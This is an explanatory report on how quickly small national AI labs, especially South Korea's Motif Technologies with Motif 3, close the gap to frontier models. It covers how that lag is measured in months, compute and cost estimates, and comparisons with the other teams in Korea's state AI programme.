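# Rapid catch-up by new national AI developers: how far small labs get in months, and what this says about the speed of progress

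## What does it mean to catch up with the frontier, and how is the gap measured in months?

In August 2026, Motif 3, a model from a South Korean startup of about 30 people called Motif Technologies, scored above every open American model of the time on a widely used index. The result raises the question of how close a lab that starts years late, with a few dozen staff and a small share of the leaders' computing power, can come to the best AI models in the world, and how many months behind them it remains. Motif is a national developer, meaning a lab that trains its own general-purpose language model outside the leading US firms, often with state support. The category is loose and includes private companies such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, as well as the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi that builds the Falcon models.

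Commentators usually give the gap between these labs and the leaders in months. To judge that figure, readers need a rough idea of how developers build a model and how testers turn its results into a single score.

### How developers build a language model

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs the model over them. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The Chinese company Z.ai pretrained its GLM-5 model on 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion for the earlier GLM-4.5, according to the article *GLM-5 Scales Up*.

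A freshly pretrained model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, because it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers fix this with post-training. They first train the model on examples of good answers, which can come from people or from another company's stronger model (one form of distillation). They then use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which the model attempts a task such as repairing a program, an automatic check grades the attempt, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Post-training needs no new pretraining run, so a lab can improve a model it already has within a few months.

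Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. A rule of thumb gives it for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, each parameter in use takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 20 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule leaves out post-training, failed runs and trial experiments, so a lab's total compute is always larger than this estimate.

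The formula counts only active parameters because a mixture-of-experts model uses just some of its parameters for each token, while a conventional "dense" model uses all of them. Most of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few blocks for each token. Artificial Analysis' *Motif 3 (Beta)* page lists 314 billion parameters for that model, of which 13 billion are active at a time. By the formula, each trillion tokens of pretraining takes about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, one twenty-fourth of what a dense model of the same size would need. The computer that runs the model still has to hold all 314 billion parameters in memory.

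So a model's total size is a bad guide to its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters and Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion, but both use 17 billion per token. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Scout and 2.2 × 10²⁴ for Maverick. Dividing these figures by six times the 17 billion parameters used per token gives roughly 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick.

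Meta released both as open-weight models, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Many developers of open-weight models still keep their training data private. Licences also differ, and Epoch's list separates unrestricted licences from those that limit use or forbid commercial use. Open weights also let a lab skip pretraining, which is the expensive part. For instance, the American company Nous Research and a partner made Hermes 2 Theta by further training Meta's Llama 3 70B. Its scores largely reflect Meta's pretraining, so measuring how far a new lab can get by itself requires a model that the lab pretrained.

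### Backward lag and forward lag

The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly released model has reached at a given date, and a follower is a developer whose best model is below it. Lags between release dates therefore leave out models that the leaders have finished but not yet released. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out that Anthropic's employees had a version of the company's Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its official launch.

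"The gap" can mean two things. The backward lag is how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands now. The forward lag is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Only the backward lag is a measurement; the forward lag is a forecast, and people who quote a gap in months nearly always mean the backward one. An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that one leader and one follower have released these models, and that today is 1 March 2026:

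| Release date | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | Leader | 40 |
| 1 May 2025 | Leader | 44 |
| 1 July 2025 | Follower | 32 |
| 1 September 2025 | Leader | 50 |
| 1 January 2026 | Leader | 58 |
| 1 March 2026 | Follower | 48 |

The frontier never stood at exactly 48, the follower's score, because it jumped from 44 to 50 on 1 September 2025. The backward lag therefore has to be estimated. Counting from the model that scored 50 gives six months, which is an underestimate because that model was already better than the follower's is now. Counting from the model that scored 44 gives ten months, which is an overestimate because that model was worse than the follower's. A third method is to fit a straight line to the leader's four releases. The best-fitting line starts at 39 in January 2025 and climbs 1.5 points a month, so it crosses 48 on 1 July 2025, which gives a lag of eight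 months.

scaling01 prefers the fitted line because it treats both sides alike and lets one see whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The drawback is that someone has to choose the shape of the line, and a smooth line hides real jumps. For a single new model the two neighbouring releases are the more honest report, since they at least show how wide the uncertainty is.

Because scores have measurement error, Epoch AI counts a follower as having caught up with an earlier model when the difference between their scores is not statistically significant. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. The rule is reasonable, but it shortens the measured lags, most of all for models with few test results, whose scores have the widest margins of error.

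The forward lag is the time the follower will take to reach today's frontier, so it depends on the follower's future pace. The follower in the table gained 16 points in eight months, or two a month. At that pace it will reach today's frontier of 58 in five months, but if it slows to one point a month it will need ten. The backward lag is eight months in both cases, because it depends on the leader's past pace. Counting the forward lag from the release of the model to be matched, as scaling01 does, would turn the five months into seven.

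A follower can reach today's frontier and still be behind the leader, because the leader may also have improved by then. The faster version of the follower gets to 58 by 1 August 2026. If the leader's line keeps its slope, it will be at 67.5 by that date, and the follower will still be more than six months behind.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Both lags need a score that is comparable across years, and single tests do not supply one. The best models soon get nearly everything right on an old benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks), while older models get nearly everything wrong on a new one. Epoch's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which joins many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It resembles item response theory, a technique that examiners use to compare pupils who sat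 different papers. Each model gets one number for capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises as capability moves past that point.

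Ho and colleagues anchored the scale to WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading, by fixing its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. They estimated the capability of GPT-5, at its high effort setting, at 2.65, which gives a predicted WinoGrande score of σ(2.65) = 1 / (1 + 0.071), or about 93%. The original GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, has a predicted score of 83%. Two and a half years of progress raise the predicted score by only ten points, so an easy test like this cannot separate strong models. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.5 and slope 4, GPT-5 should score 65% and GPT-4 should score 3%.

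Ho and colleagues worked backward from 1,324 known scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores together. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as a chain of other models links those benchmarks. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page. Epoch rescales multiple-choice tests so that pure guessing scores zero, uses each model's best result across its settings, and leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores.

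Only differences between scores on the scale are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty does not change any prediction. The scale has no maximum, and for the published version Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Dividing a gap in points by the frontier's rate of improvement gives the gap in months. Epoch AI fitted a line to the record-setting models since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer, and found that scores rose 14 points a year. Frontier models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. A gap of seven points therefore equals 14 months at the older pace and six months at the newer one. A backward lag can shrink because the frontier has sped up, even if the follower is as far behind in capability as before.

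The same conversion shows how uncertain the scores are. For Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, Epoch's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, a range equal to more than four months of frontier progress. Scores also change when Epoch refits the index to new data. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in an earlier table and 147 in the September 2026 data, though by then Epoch was also pooling each model's settings. For that reason alone, a lag calculated from two editions of the index can be off by a couple of months.

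The ECI also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false but accept for simplicity. The assumption works tolerably, since the predictions account for about 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But the errors have a pattern. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A small lab that focuses entirely on one skill may get a low ECI and still be close to the frontier in that skill.

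### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The other common measure, and the one that brought Motif 3 attention, is much simpler to build. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs each model through a fixed set of evaluations and takes a weighted average of the results. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index (AAII), from November 2026, has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives Mistral Large 4's category results as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, which average to its index score of 26.

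Most of the components are already percentages. The exception is AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects worth 15% of the index. Judges compare models' work in pairs, and Artificial Analysis uses the results to compute Elo ratings, as in chess. To fit these ratings into the average, it subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,812 becomes 0.656 and adds 9.8 of a possible 15 points to the index.

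The result always lies between 0 and 100, so equal steps are not equally hard. A rise from 50 to 60 multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, while a rise from 85 to 95 more than triples them. As a leader nears the top, its measured progress slows even if its real progress doesn't, and the gap to a lower-scoring follower seems to shrink. scaling01 corrects for this by converting AAII scores to log-odds before comparing them with the ECI.

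Artificial Analysis's own remedy is to swap in harder tests, which creates the bigger problem for anyone measuring lags. When version 4.0 replaced its predecessor in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50 or below, as VentureBeat reported. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 under version 4.0 at its launch on 9 June. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 60 under version 4.1, and in September Artificial Analysis gave it 50 under version 4.3. Because the tests changed, comparing September scores with June ones would wrongly suggest that the frontier had gone backwards.

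The point gap between models also depends on the AAII version. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5. At the same time, the firm launched a separate Progress Index, intended for comparisons over time, which uses item response theory, as the ECI does. AAII scores are good for ranking models within one version, and a lag calculated from them is only meaningful if every model was scored on the same version.

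The choice of index affects the result as much as anything else in the calculation. Using fitted lines for both, scaling01 put Kimi K3's backward lag at about 2.9 months on the AAII and 6.1 on the ECI. Weighting probably explains part of the difference. The firm that built the AAII gave agent tasks and coding 58% of the weight at the time, and Kimi K3 was strongest in those skills.

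## How far did Motif, a Korean startup of about 30 people, get in eighteen months?

Motif Technologies began in February 2025 as a spin-off from Moreh, a South Korean AI infrastructure software company. That June it released its first pretrained language model, with 2.6 billion parameters, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). Motif-2-12.7B, with 12.7 billion parameters, followed in November. A reasoning version came out on 4 December 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* page.

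Motif 3 is 25 times as large. Early in 2026 the company won a late place in South Korea's national AI programme, a contest in which the state gives teams processors, and started the new model from scratch. About five months later, in July, it released a preview that scored 44 on the AAII, level with DeepSeek's V4 Pro (Seo, 2026, *Motif Enters the Open-Source Top Three*). It released the final weights on 13 August under the permissive MIT licence (Lee, 2026, *Motif 3 Is the Top Korean Model on a Global AI Scorecard*). The final model scored 47 on version 4.1.1 of the index, and the next-best Korean entry scored 37 (Seo, 2026, *Motif 3 Comes First in Global Evaluation*).

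Part of the rise from 44 to 47 came from a change in scoring. Version 4.1.1, released on 6 August, had better automatic graders and a corrected banking test, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly for models generally. The preview's score rose to 45.3, according to LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which copies Artificial Analysis's results, so the last month of work improved the model by about two points.

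Even the preview was ahead of the best open American models. LLMBase lists Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines, at 42.3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 38.3. Kan and colleagues point out that Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first funding round, while Motif has raised $17 million in total. They also note that open models are not the core business of either American company.

### The five months and the $15 million

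Motif had 768 of Nvidia's B200 processors, which draw less than two megawatts, and Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3 cost about $15 million at current prices, experiments included. They do not show their working, but a rough check is possible, because Lim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Motif 3*, the company's technical report, give the size of the model and of its training data. The calculation needs these inputs:

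| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 13.2 billion | Lim and colleagues |
| Pretraining tokens | 12.5 trillion | Lim and colleagues |
| Processors | 768 B200s | Kan and colleagues |
| Peak speed of one B200 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second | Assumption, for 16-bit arithmetic |
| Utilisation (share of peak speed spent on useful work) | 20% to 40% | Assumption |
| Rental price | $5 per processor-hour | Assumption |

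By the rule of thumb, pretraining took 6 × (13.2 × 10⁹) × (12.5 × 10¹²) = 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of Epoch AI's figure for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The 768 processors have a combined peak speed of 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would finish pretraining in 17 days at 40% utilisation, or 33 days at 20%.

The real run could fall outside that range. Motif did the arithmetic for the model's experts in an 8-bit format, which B200s handle faster than 16-bit. But restarts and the last stages of pretraining, on texts of up to 256,000 tokens, would have slowed the run.

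Pretraining therefore used only 11% to 22% of the roughly 2.8 million processor-hours that the whole cluster could supply in five months. At $5 an hour, the five months cost $14 million, close to the $15 million estimate, and pretraining alone cost $1.5 million to $3.1 million. The match gives some support to the estimate, but Kan and colleagues may have calculated it the same way, in which case the match is not an independent check. The calculation also assumes that Motif had every processor from the first day and kept them all busy.

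The company didn't pay this bill. By its own account, as Seo reported it, the government provided about 700 processors. At market prices, the computing would have cost nearly all the money Motif had ever raised. ZDNet Korea reported on 27 May 2026 that Motif had raised 24 billion won (about $17 million at 1,400 won to the dollar), so most of Motif's total funding may have arrived when work on Motif 3 was well under way.

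Trial runs took up some of the other months. The team tested its design choices on models of about 10 billion parameters before it committed the whole cluster. One trial tested Motif's version of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text when it predicts the next token. This version subtracts one pattern of attention from another to cancel out irrelevant context, and it stores what it has computed from the earlier text in compressed form, as DeepSeek's models do. In the trial, it matched the next-token prediction accuracy of DeepSeek's design with 9.2% fewer training tokens.

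Motif also built its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which can treat frequent word pairs such as "of the" as single tokens. Lim and colleagues estimate that the training text, which came to 12.5 trillion tokens, would have come to more than 15 trillion with the tokenizers of Qwen, DeepSeek or OpenAI. Since training compute grows with the number of tokens, Motif needed about a sixth less compute to process the same text.

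The full run still had problems with the routers, which pick eight of 384 experts for each token. If a router picks a few experts slightly more often, those experts get more training, which makes the router pick them even more, until the rest are useless. Motif added random noise to the routers early in training to prevent this, but it happened anyway in some of the early layers. The engineers then replaced the broken router with a copy of one from a neighbouring layer that still worked. After they had done this a few times, the problem did not return.

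Post-training was the other large job. The pretraining data include material collected up to March 2026, so pretraining cannot have ended before then, and the preview came out on 14 July. In between, the team had to carry out these steps:

1. They trained a preliminary assistant, looked for the decisions at which it went wrong in long tasks, and wrote corrected examples. Then they discarded that assistant and trained a new one from the pretrained model, using the larger set of examples.
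2. From this general assistant they trained seven specialists. Six learned by reinforcement learning: one each for tool use, office work, long documents, mathematics, code and science, and conversation. The seventh, for software engineering, learned from successful solutions that had passed the projects' own tests.
3. They merged the specialists into one model. The general assistant wrote an answer, the relevant specialist rated how likely it would have been to choose each token, and training shifted the assistant towards the specialist's preferences. This is distillation, but from Motif's own models.

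The specialist for long documents also learned when to decline a question. It earned 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partly right one, 0.333 for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. Leaving partly right answers aside, a guess was better than declining only if its chance of being right was above one in three. The effect of the rewards was visible in Motif 3, which went on to do well on a test of whether models make up facts.

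Motif may also have used the cluster for other work. Lee reports that Motif developed separate components for images, audio and video in parallel, the largest with 7 billion parameters.

### Motif 3 against the Chinese models

Motif Technologies' model card compares Motif 3 with five Chinese models. Motif 3 uses 13.2 billion parameters per token, while MiniMax M3, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro use between 23 and 49 billion. The card doesn't list a size for the fifth, Qwen3.7 Max. Motif tested its own model and took the other models' scores from public leaderboards. Higher scores are better in every row.

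| Benchmark | Motif 3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | MiniMax M3 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work) | 38.7 | 40.2 | 37.8 | 34.4 | 44.4 | 39.0 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | 94.7 | 96.2 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 88.9 | 94.7 |
| τ³-Banking (banking tasks with tools) | 35.3 | 30.1 | 13.6 | 23.3 | 15.3 | 12.0 |
| ITBench-AA (diagnosing system faults) | 51.5 | 38.3 | 40.3 | 31.2 | – | 42.5 |
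| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 76.2 | 77.4 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 75.0 | 80.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 74.9 | 64.0 | 61.8 | 65.9 | 65.2 | 75.0 |
| SciCode (code for scientific research) | 40.6 | 50.0 | 43.8 | 53.5 | 45.4 | 53.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 83.2 | 89.8 | 83.8 | 81.8 | – | 90.0 |
| Apex Shortlist (competition mathematics) | 75.5 | 85.8 | 71.1 | 77.4 | – | 44.5 |
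| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 83.4 | 88.8 | 86.8 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 37.0 | 37.5 | 30.1 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 41.4 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 6.6 | 12.9 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 3.7 | 11.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy (recall of facts) | 30.1 | 42.9 | 23.7 | 32.6 | 16.7 | 31.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination (not inventing facts) | 71.6 | 5.9 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
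| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 72.3 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 76.7 | 80.3 | 75.0 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 78.2 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 79.1 |

Motif 3 is clearly best on the banking test and just behind Qwen3.7 Max on Terminal-Bench. Lee's article ranks it first on Terminal-Bench but leaves out this Qwen model. Its lead on ITBench-AA is less meaningful than it looks, since Motif used only the public part of that test. Motif 3 is weakest in science. It comes last on GPQA Diamond, more than nine points behind the best rival, and last on SciCode by three points. On CritPt it beats two of the five rivals but gets only half of DeepSeek's score. It ranks in the middle on most of the other tests, which is still a good result for the model with the fewest active parameters.

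Artificial Analysis's tests of the final model, which Opper's *Motif 3* page reproduces, roughly agree with the card: 83% on GPQA Diamond, 37% on Humanity's Last Exam and 42% on SciCode. Artificial Analysis had scored the preview slightly higher in science, at 86.9% on GPQA Diamond and 44.3% on SciCode. The score for reasoning over long documents rose from 61.3% for the preview to 76% for the final model, although part of that rise may come from the new grader.

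Three agent tests make up half of the index on which Motif 3 scored 47 points. GDPval-AA counts for 20%, Terminal-Bench for 16% and τ³-Banking for 14%, while GPQA Diamond, SciCode and CritPt together count for 20%, according to Artificial Analysis. Applying the index's published weights to the scores on the card gives 47.4 for Motif 3. As a check, the same calculation gives 45.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, close to the 45.3 that LLMBase lists.

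Motif 3's index score depends heavily on two tests, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench. The five Chinese models average 18.9 on the first and 66.4 on the second. With those averages in place of Motif 3's own scores, the same calculation gives it 43.7 points, somewhat below DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Its strength on these tests is unsurprising, since Motif trained a specialist model on command-line tasks and other tool use, but anyone who wants a model for scientific work would find it weaker than they would expect from its index score.

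### Five to seven months behind

To date the backward lag, one has to find when the frontier passed 47 on the same version of the index. LLMBase doesn't name the version it copied in August, but its score of 63.1 for Claude Opus 5 fits the 63 that Artificial Analysis published for version 4.1.1. Each of these closed models set a new record on that list at its release:

| Release date | Model | Score |
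|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 43.3 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 45.5 |
| 17 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.4 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 53.1 |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.0 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 56.3 |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 |

Motif 3's score of 47 falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models came out 6.2 and 5.8 months before 13 August, so the final version of Motif 3 was about six months behind. The preview's lag is harder to estimate because its score of 45.3 falls between those of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out 7.1 and 5.2 months before it. The preview nearly equalled GPT-5.3 Codex.

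When Motif announced the preview, it said it had narrowed the gap with the world's leading models to three to five months, Seo reported. On this index, five months is just about defensible, but three is too short, because three months before the preview the frontier was already at 53.1, nearly eight points above the preview's score. The gap was no shorter at the final release.

The gap looks much larger in points. When the preview came out with a score of 44, the three best models had 60, 59 and 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). In August the final model was again 16 points behind the leader. The best models improved a great deal in the first half of 2026, so a six-month lag left Motif 3 well short of them.

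Motif 3 did not keep its high rank among open models for long. Lee reported that it ranked fourth worldwide in that group and quoted the company's boast of the world's best "intelligence per FLOP". On 17 August, four days after the release, Willison (2026) noted in *9 posts tagged "artificial-analysis"* that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52, five points more than Motif 3. Qwen has 27 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Motif 3's total, so it needs far less memory. It may well use all of them for every token, which would require more computation per token than Motif 3 does.

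Nearly all models score lower on later versions of the index. Opper lists Motif 3 at 33.6 on an unnamed "previous version", in 108th place among 524 models. If that is version 4.3, from September, the gap to Claude Opus 5 barely changed, from 16 points to about 17, since Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5 a score of 51 on that version. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, an updated version of the DeepSeek model in Motif's comparison, scored 36. The harder tests therefore do not seem to have hurt Motif 3 in particular.

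Motif 3 may do less well on the newest tests. On AA-Briefcase, the set of long office projects that entered the index with version 5, Opper gives Motif 3 a rating of 992, while Kimi K3 had 1,547 in July. If the two ratings are on the same scale, judges would prefer Kimi K3's work about 96% of the time. A full score on version 5 would settle the matter, but on its page for the preview, Artificial Analysis shows none for version 5.0.2 and notes that the model has no public API, the online connection through which testers normally run a model.

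### What the five months leave out

Motif 3 took five months from its start to its preview, but that is a poor estimate of how long a new team would need, because Motif had already trained two generations of models. Several parts of Motif 3 build on that earlier work. Its attention design extends one the company had developed before. Its training schedule, which gradually moves from general text towards mathematics, code and science, follows Motif 2's. The method for dividing the work of Muon, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, among many processors also comes from Motif 2, though Lim and colleagues had to adapt it to a mixture-of-experts model.

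Moreh's contribution is harder to measure. The parent firm's business was infrastructure software, and the technical report describes much work of that kind: custom programs for the processors, a modified training framework, and ways to hide the time processors spend waiting for one another. A team that had to learn this work on the job would probably have lost months. Junghwan Lim, Motif's chief executive and the report's first author, repeats a former employee's remark in Seo (2026), *Motif, the Korean AI That Nvidia Chose*, that the processors at another AI company sit idle compared with Motif's. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but one would expect high utilisation from people with this background.

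Lim told Seo in November 2026 that Motif had 31 staff, of whom 14 worked directly on models, the same number as during the contest. The technical report has 27 authors, so the 14 must be a narrow count. About 70% of the team's training text came from data that Nvidia had published. Even so, the team is tiny for a model of this size. The eighteen months since the spin-off are a better measure of its pace than the five months, though they still leave out whatever the founders had learned at Moreh.

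The contest's organisers eliminated Motif on 18 August, ending its state support. Nvidia's venture arm had already contacted the company in July, straight after the preview. On 9 November Nvidia announced plans to invest in Motif and two other Korean AI companies, Upstage and RLWRLD (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA announces Point2 investment and plans backing for Korean AI firms*, 2026). When Lim spoke to Seo nine days later, the deal had not closed and the amount was still confidential.

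Motif plans to release Motif 4 in the first quarter of 2027, with more reinforcement learning and a licence that brings in money. Under the current licence, the telecoms company KT sells access to Motif 3 and owes Motif nothing. Lim wants Motif 4 to rank in the global top five. He may mean the top five developers. Meta ranked fifth among developers in August, when its best model scored 56.8 points, almost ten more than Motif 3, and it has since released a stronger model.

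## How did the other teams in South Korea's national programme do?

Motif was one of four teams with much the same state support in the second round of South Korea's Independent AI Foundation Model project. The others were Upstage, which is also a startup, the telecoms company SK Telecom, and LG AI Research, which belongs to the LG conglomerate. All four worked in one country over the same months, which makes the project a rough natural experiment. On the version of the AAII that gave Motif 3 a score of 47, the other three teams scored 37, 35 and 31. This suggests that state support alone isn't enough to bring a lab within six months of the frontier.

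### A contest with eliminations

The government announced the project in June 2025. It wanted a model that Korean organisations could train, modify and run without depending on a foreign lab, and it set up a tournament instead of picking one company. According to Kan and colleagues, fifteen consortia applied, ten passed a document review, and in August 2025 the government chose five: Upstage, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It planned to drop one team about every six months and give that team's resources to the others, until two remained.

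For the first round, the state rented computing power equivalent to about 3,000 Nvidia H100 processors from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams to use. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly on books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams shared, and gave each team about $2 million to buy its own data. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. The whole budget is about $350 million.

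Each team's support grew from around 768 B200 processors in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second half, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026) in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*. Ahn (2026) reports in *120 Billion Won of GPUs for Three National AI Teams* that a ministry official put the cost of renting about 1,000 processors for six months at about 40 billion won per team. This is about $6.50 per processor-hour at 1,400 won to the dollar. The estimate of Motif's costs assumed $5 per processor-hour. At the official's price, Motif's five months would have cost about $18 million instead of $14 million.

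### Four models of very different sizes

The table compares the second-round models and adds SK Telecom's first-round model, A.X K1. The compute estimates use the same rule of thumb as before, and dashes mark missing figures.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | AAII 4.1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Startup of about 30 people | 314 billion | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 9.9 × 10²³ | 47 |
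| Solar Open 2 | Upstage, a startup that has raised about $520 million | 250 billion | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 9.0 × 10²³ | 37 |
| A.X K2 | Consortium led by SK Telecom | 688 billion | – | – | – | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | Over 600 billion | – | – | – | 31 |
| A.X K1 (first round) | SK Telecom and seven partners | 519 billion | 33 billion | About 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | – |

Upstage's figures come from the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), and DigitalToday (2026) is the source for its funding. The size of A.X K2 comes from Ahn and Seo's *LG, SKT and Upstage Clear the Second Hurdle* (2026), and the details of A.X K1 come from Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push*. The size of K-EXAONE 2.0 is inferred from Kan and colleagues' remark that the two startups' models are less than half as large as the other two.

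All three of Motif's rivals were more than eight months behind the frontier when Artificial Analysis published their scores on 13 August. GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, scores 43.3 on version 4.1.1 of the index, compared with 37 for Upstage's Solar Open 2. In June, Upstage had said that a preview of the model was level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, citing its score of 44.4 on version 4.0. But on version 4.1.1, Sonnet 4.6 scores 48.4, 11 points more than the finished Solar Open 2.

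The teams improved a great deal between rounds. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said that the first Solar Open could proofread, answer questions and search, but couldn't call the software tools that an agent needs. Upstage reports that Solar Open 2 scores 86.8 on Ko-GDPval, a test of Korean office work, up from 3.4 for the first model and about level with DeepSeek V4 Pro. SK Telecom reports that A.X K2 beat A.X K1 by an average of 32 percentage points across 14 benchmarks, and by about 84 on tests of long documents and agent tasks. If those tests are scored out of 100, A.X K1 averaged no more than about 16 on them. In both cases the largest gains came in agent tasks, which the first-round models could barely do.

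LG fell from first place to last. It led the first round's benchmarks with 33.6 points out of 40 (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026, *Latecomer Motif Leads the Global Benchmark*) but scored 20.6 in the second. The second round used much harsher marking, so the lower score doesn't mean that LG's model got worse. Even a team with Motif's AAII score and full marks on everything else would have scored only 26.9. But LG conceded that its gains might look modest and blamed the work of moving to a much larger model, which it considers necessary for competing with the leaders. To speed up the move, it used "upcycling", which means starting the large model from the trained parameters of a smaller one (Jung, 2026, *Efficiency Decides the Final Four*).

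### Why Motif scored higher

The two startups' models, Motif 3 and Solar Open 2, used nearly the same amount of pretraining compute, so compute does not explain the ten-point gap between them. Size and a rich parent company did not help either, since the two conglomerates' models have more than twice as many parameters as Motif 3 but scored 12 and 16 points lower.

Training a larger model may even have been a disadvantage, because each round lasted six months and a longer pretraining run would leave less time for trial runs and post-training. A.X K1 took about twice as much pretraining compute as Motif 3. Under the assumptions used for Motif, that would mean five to ten weeks on 768 B200s. This explanation is a guess, and it fits SK Telecom less well than LG, because SK Telecom trained A.X K1 in four months on 1,000 of its own processors, without state support.

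The teams also had different aims. SK Telecom designed A.X K1 for Korean from the start and meant to use it as a teacher for smaller industrial models. Upstage aimed at Korean office work, and by its own tests Solar Open 2 came first on average across a set of Korean benchmarks, ahead of closed labs' faster, cheaper models. Motif put global competition first. Its chief executive, Junghwan Lim, said the team had no capacity left for Korean and had much less Korean data than its rivals (Kim Mi-jung, 2026, *AI Contest Scores Unveiled*). The AAII doesn't test Korean, so the rivals got no credit there for their work on the language.

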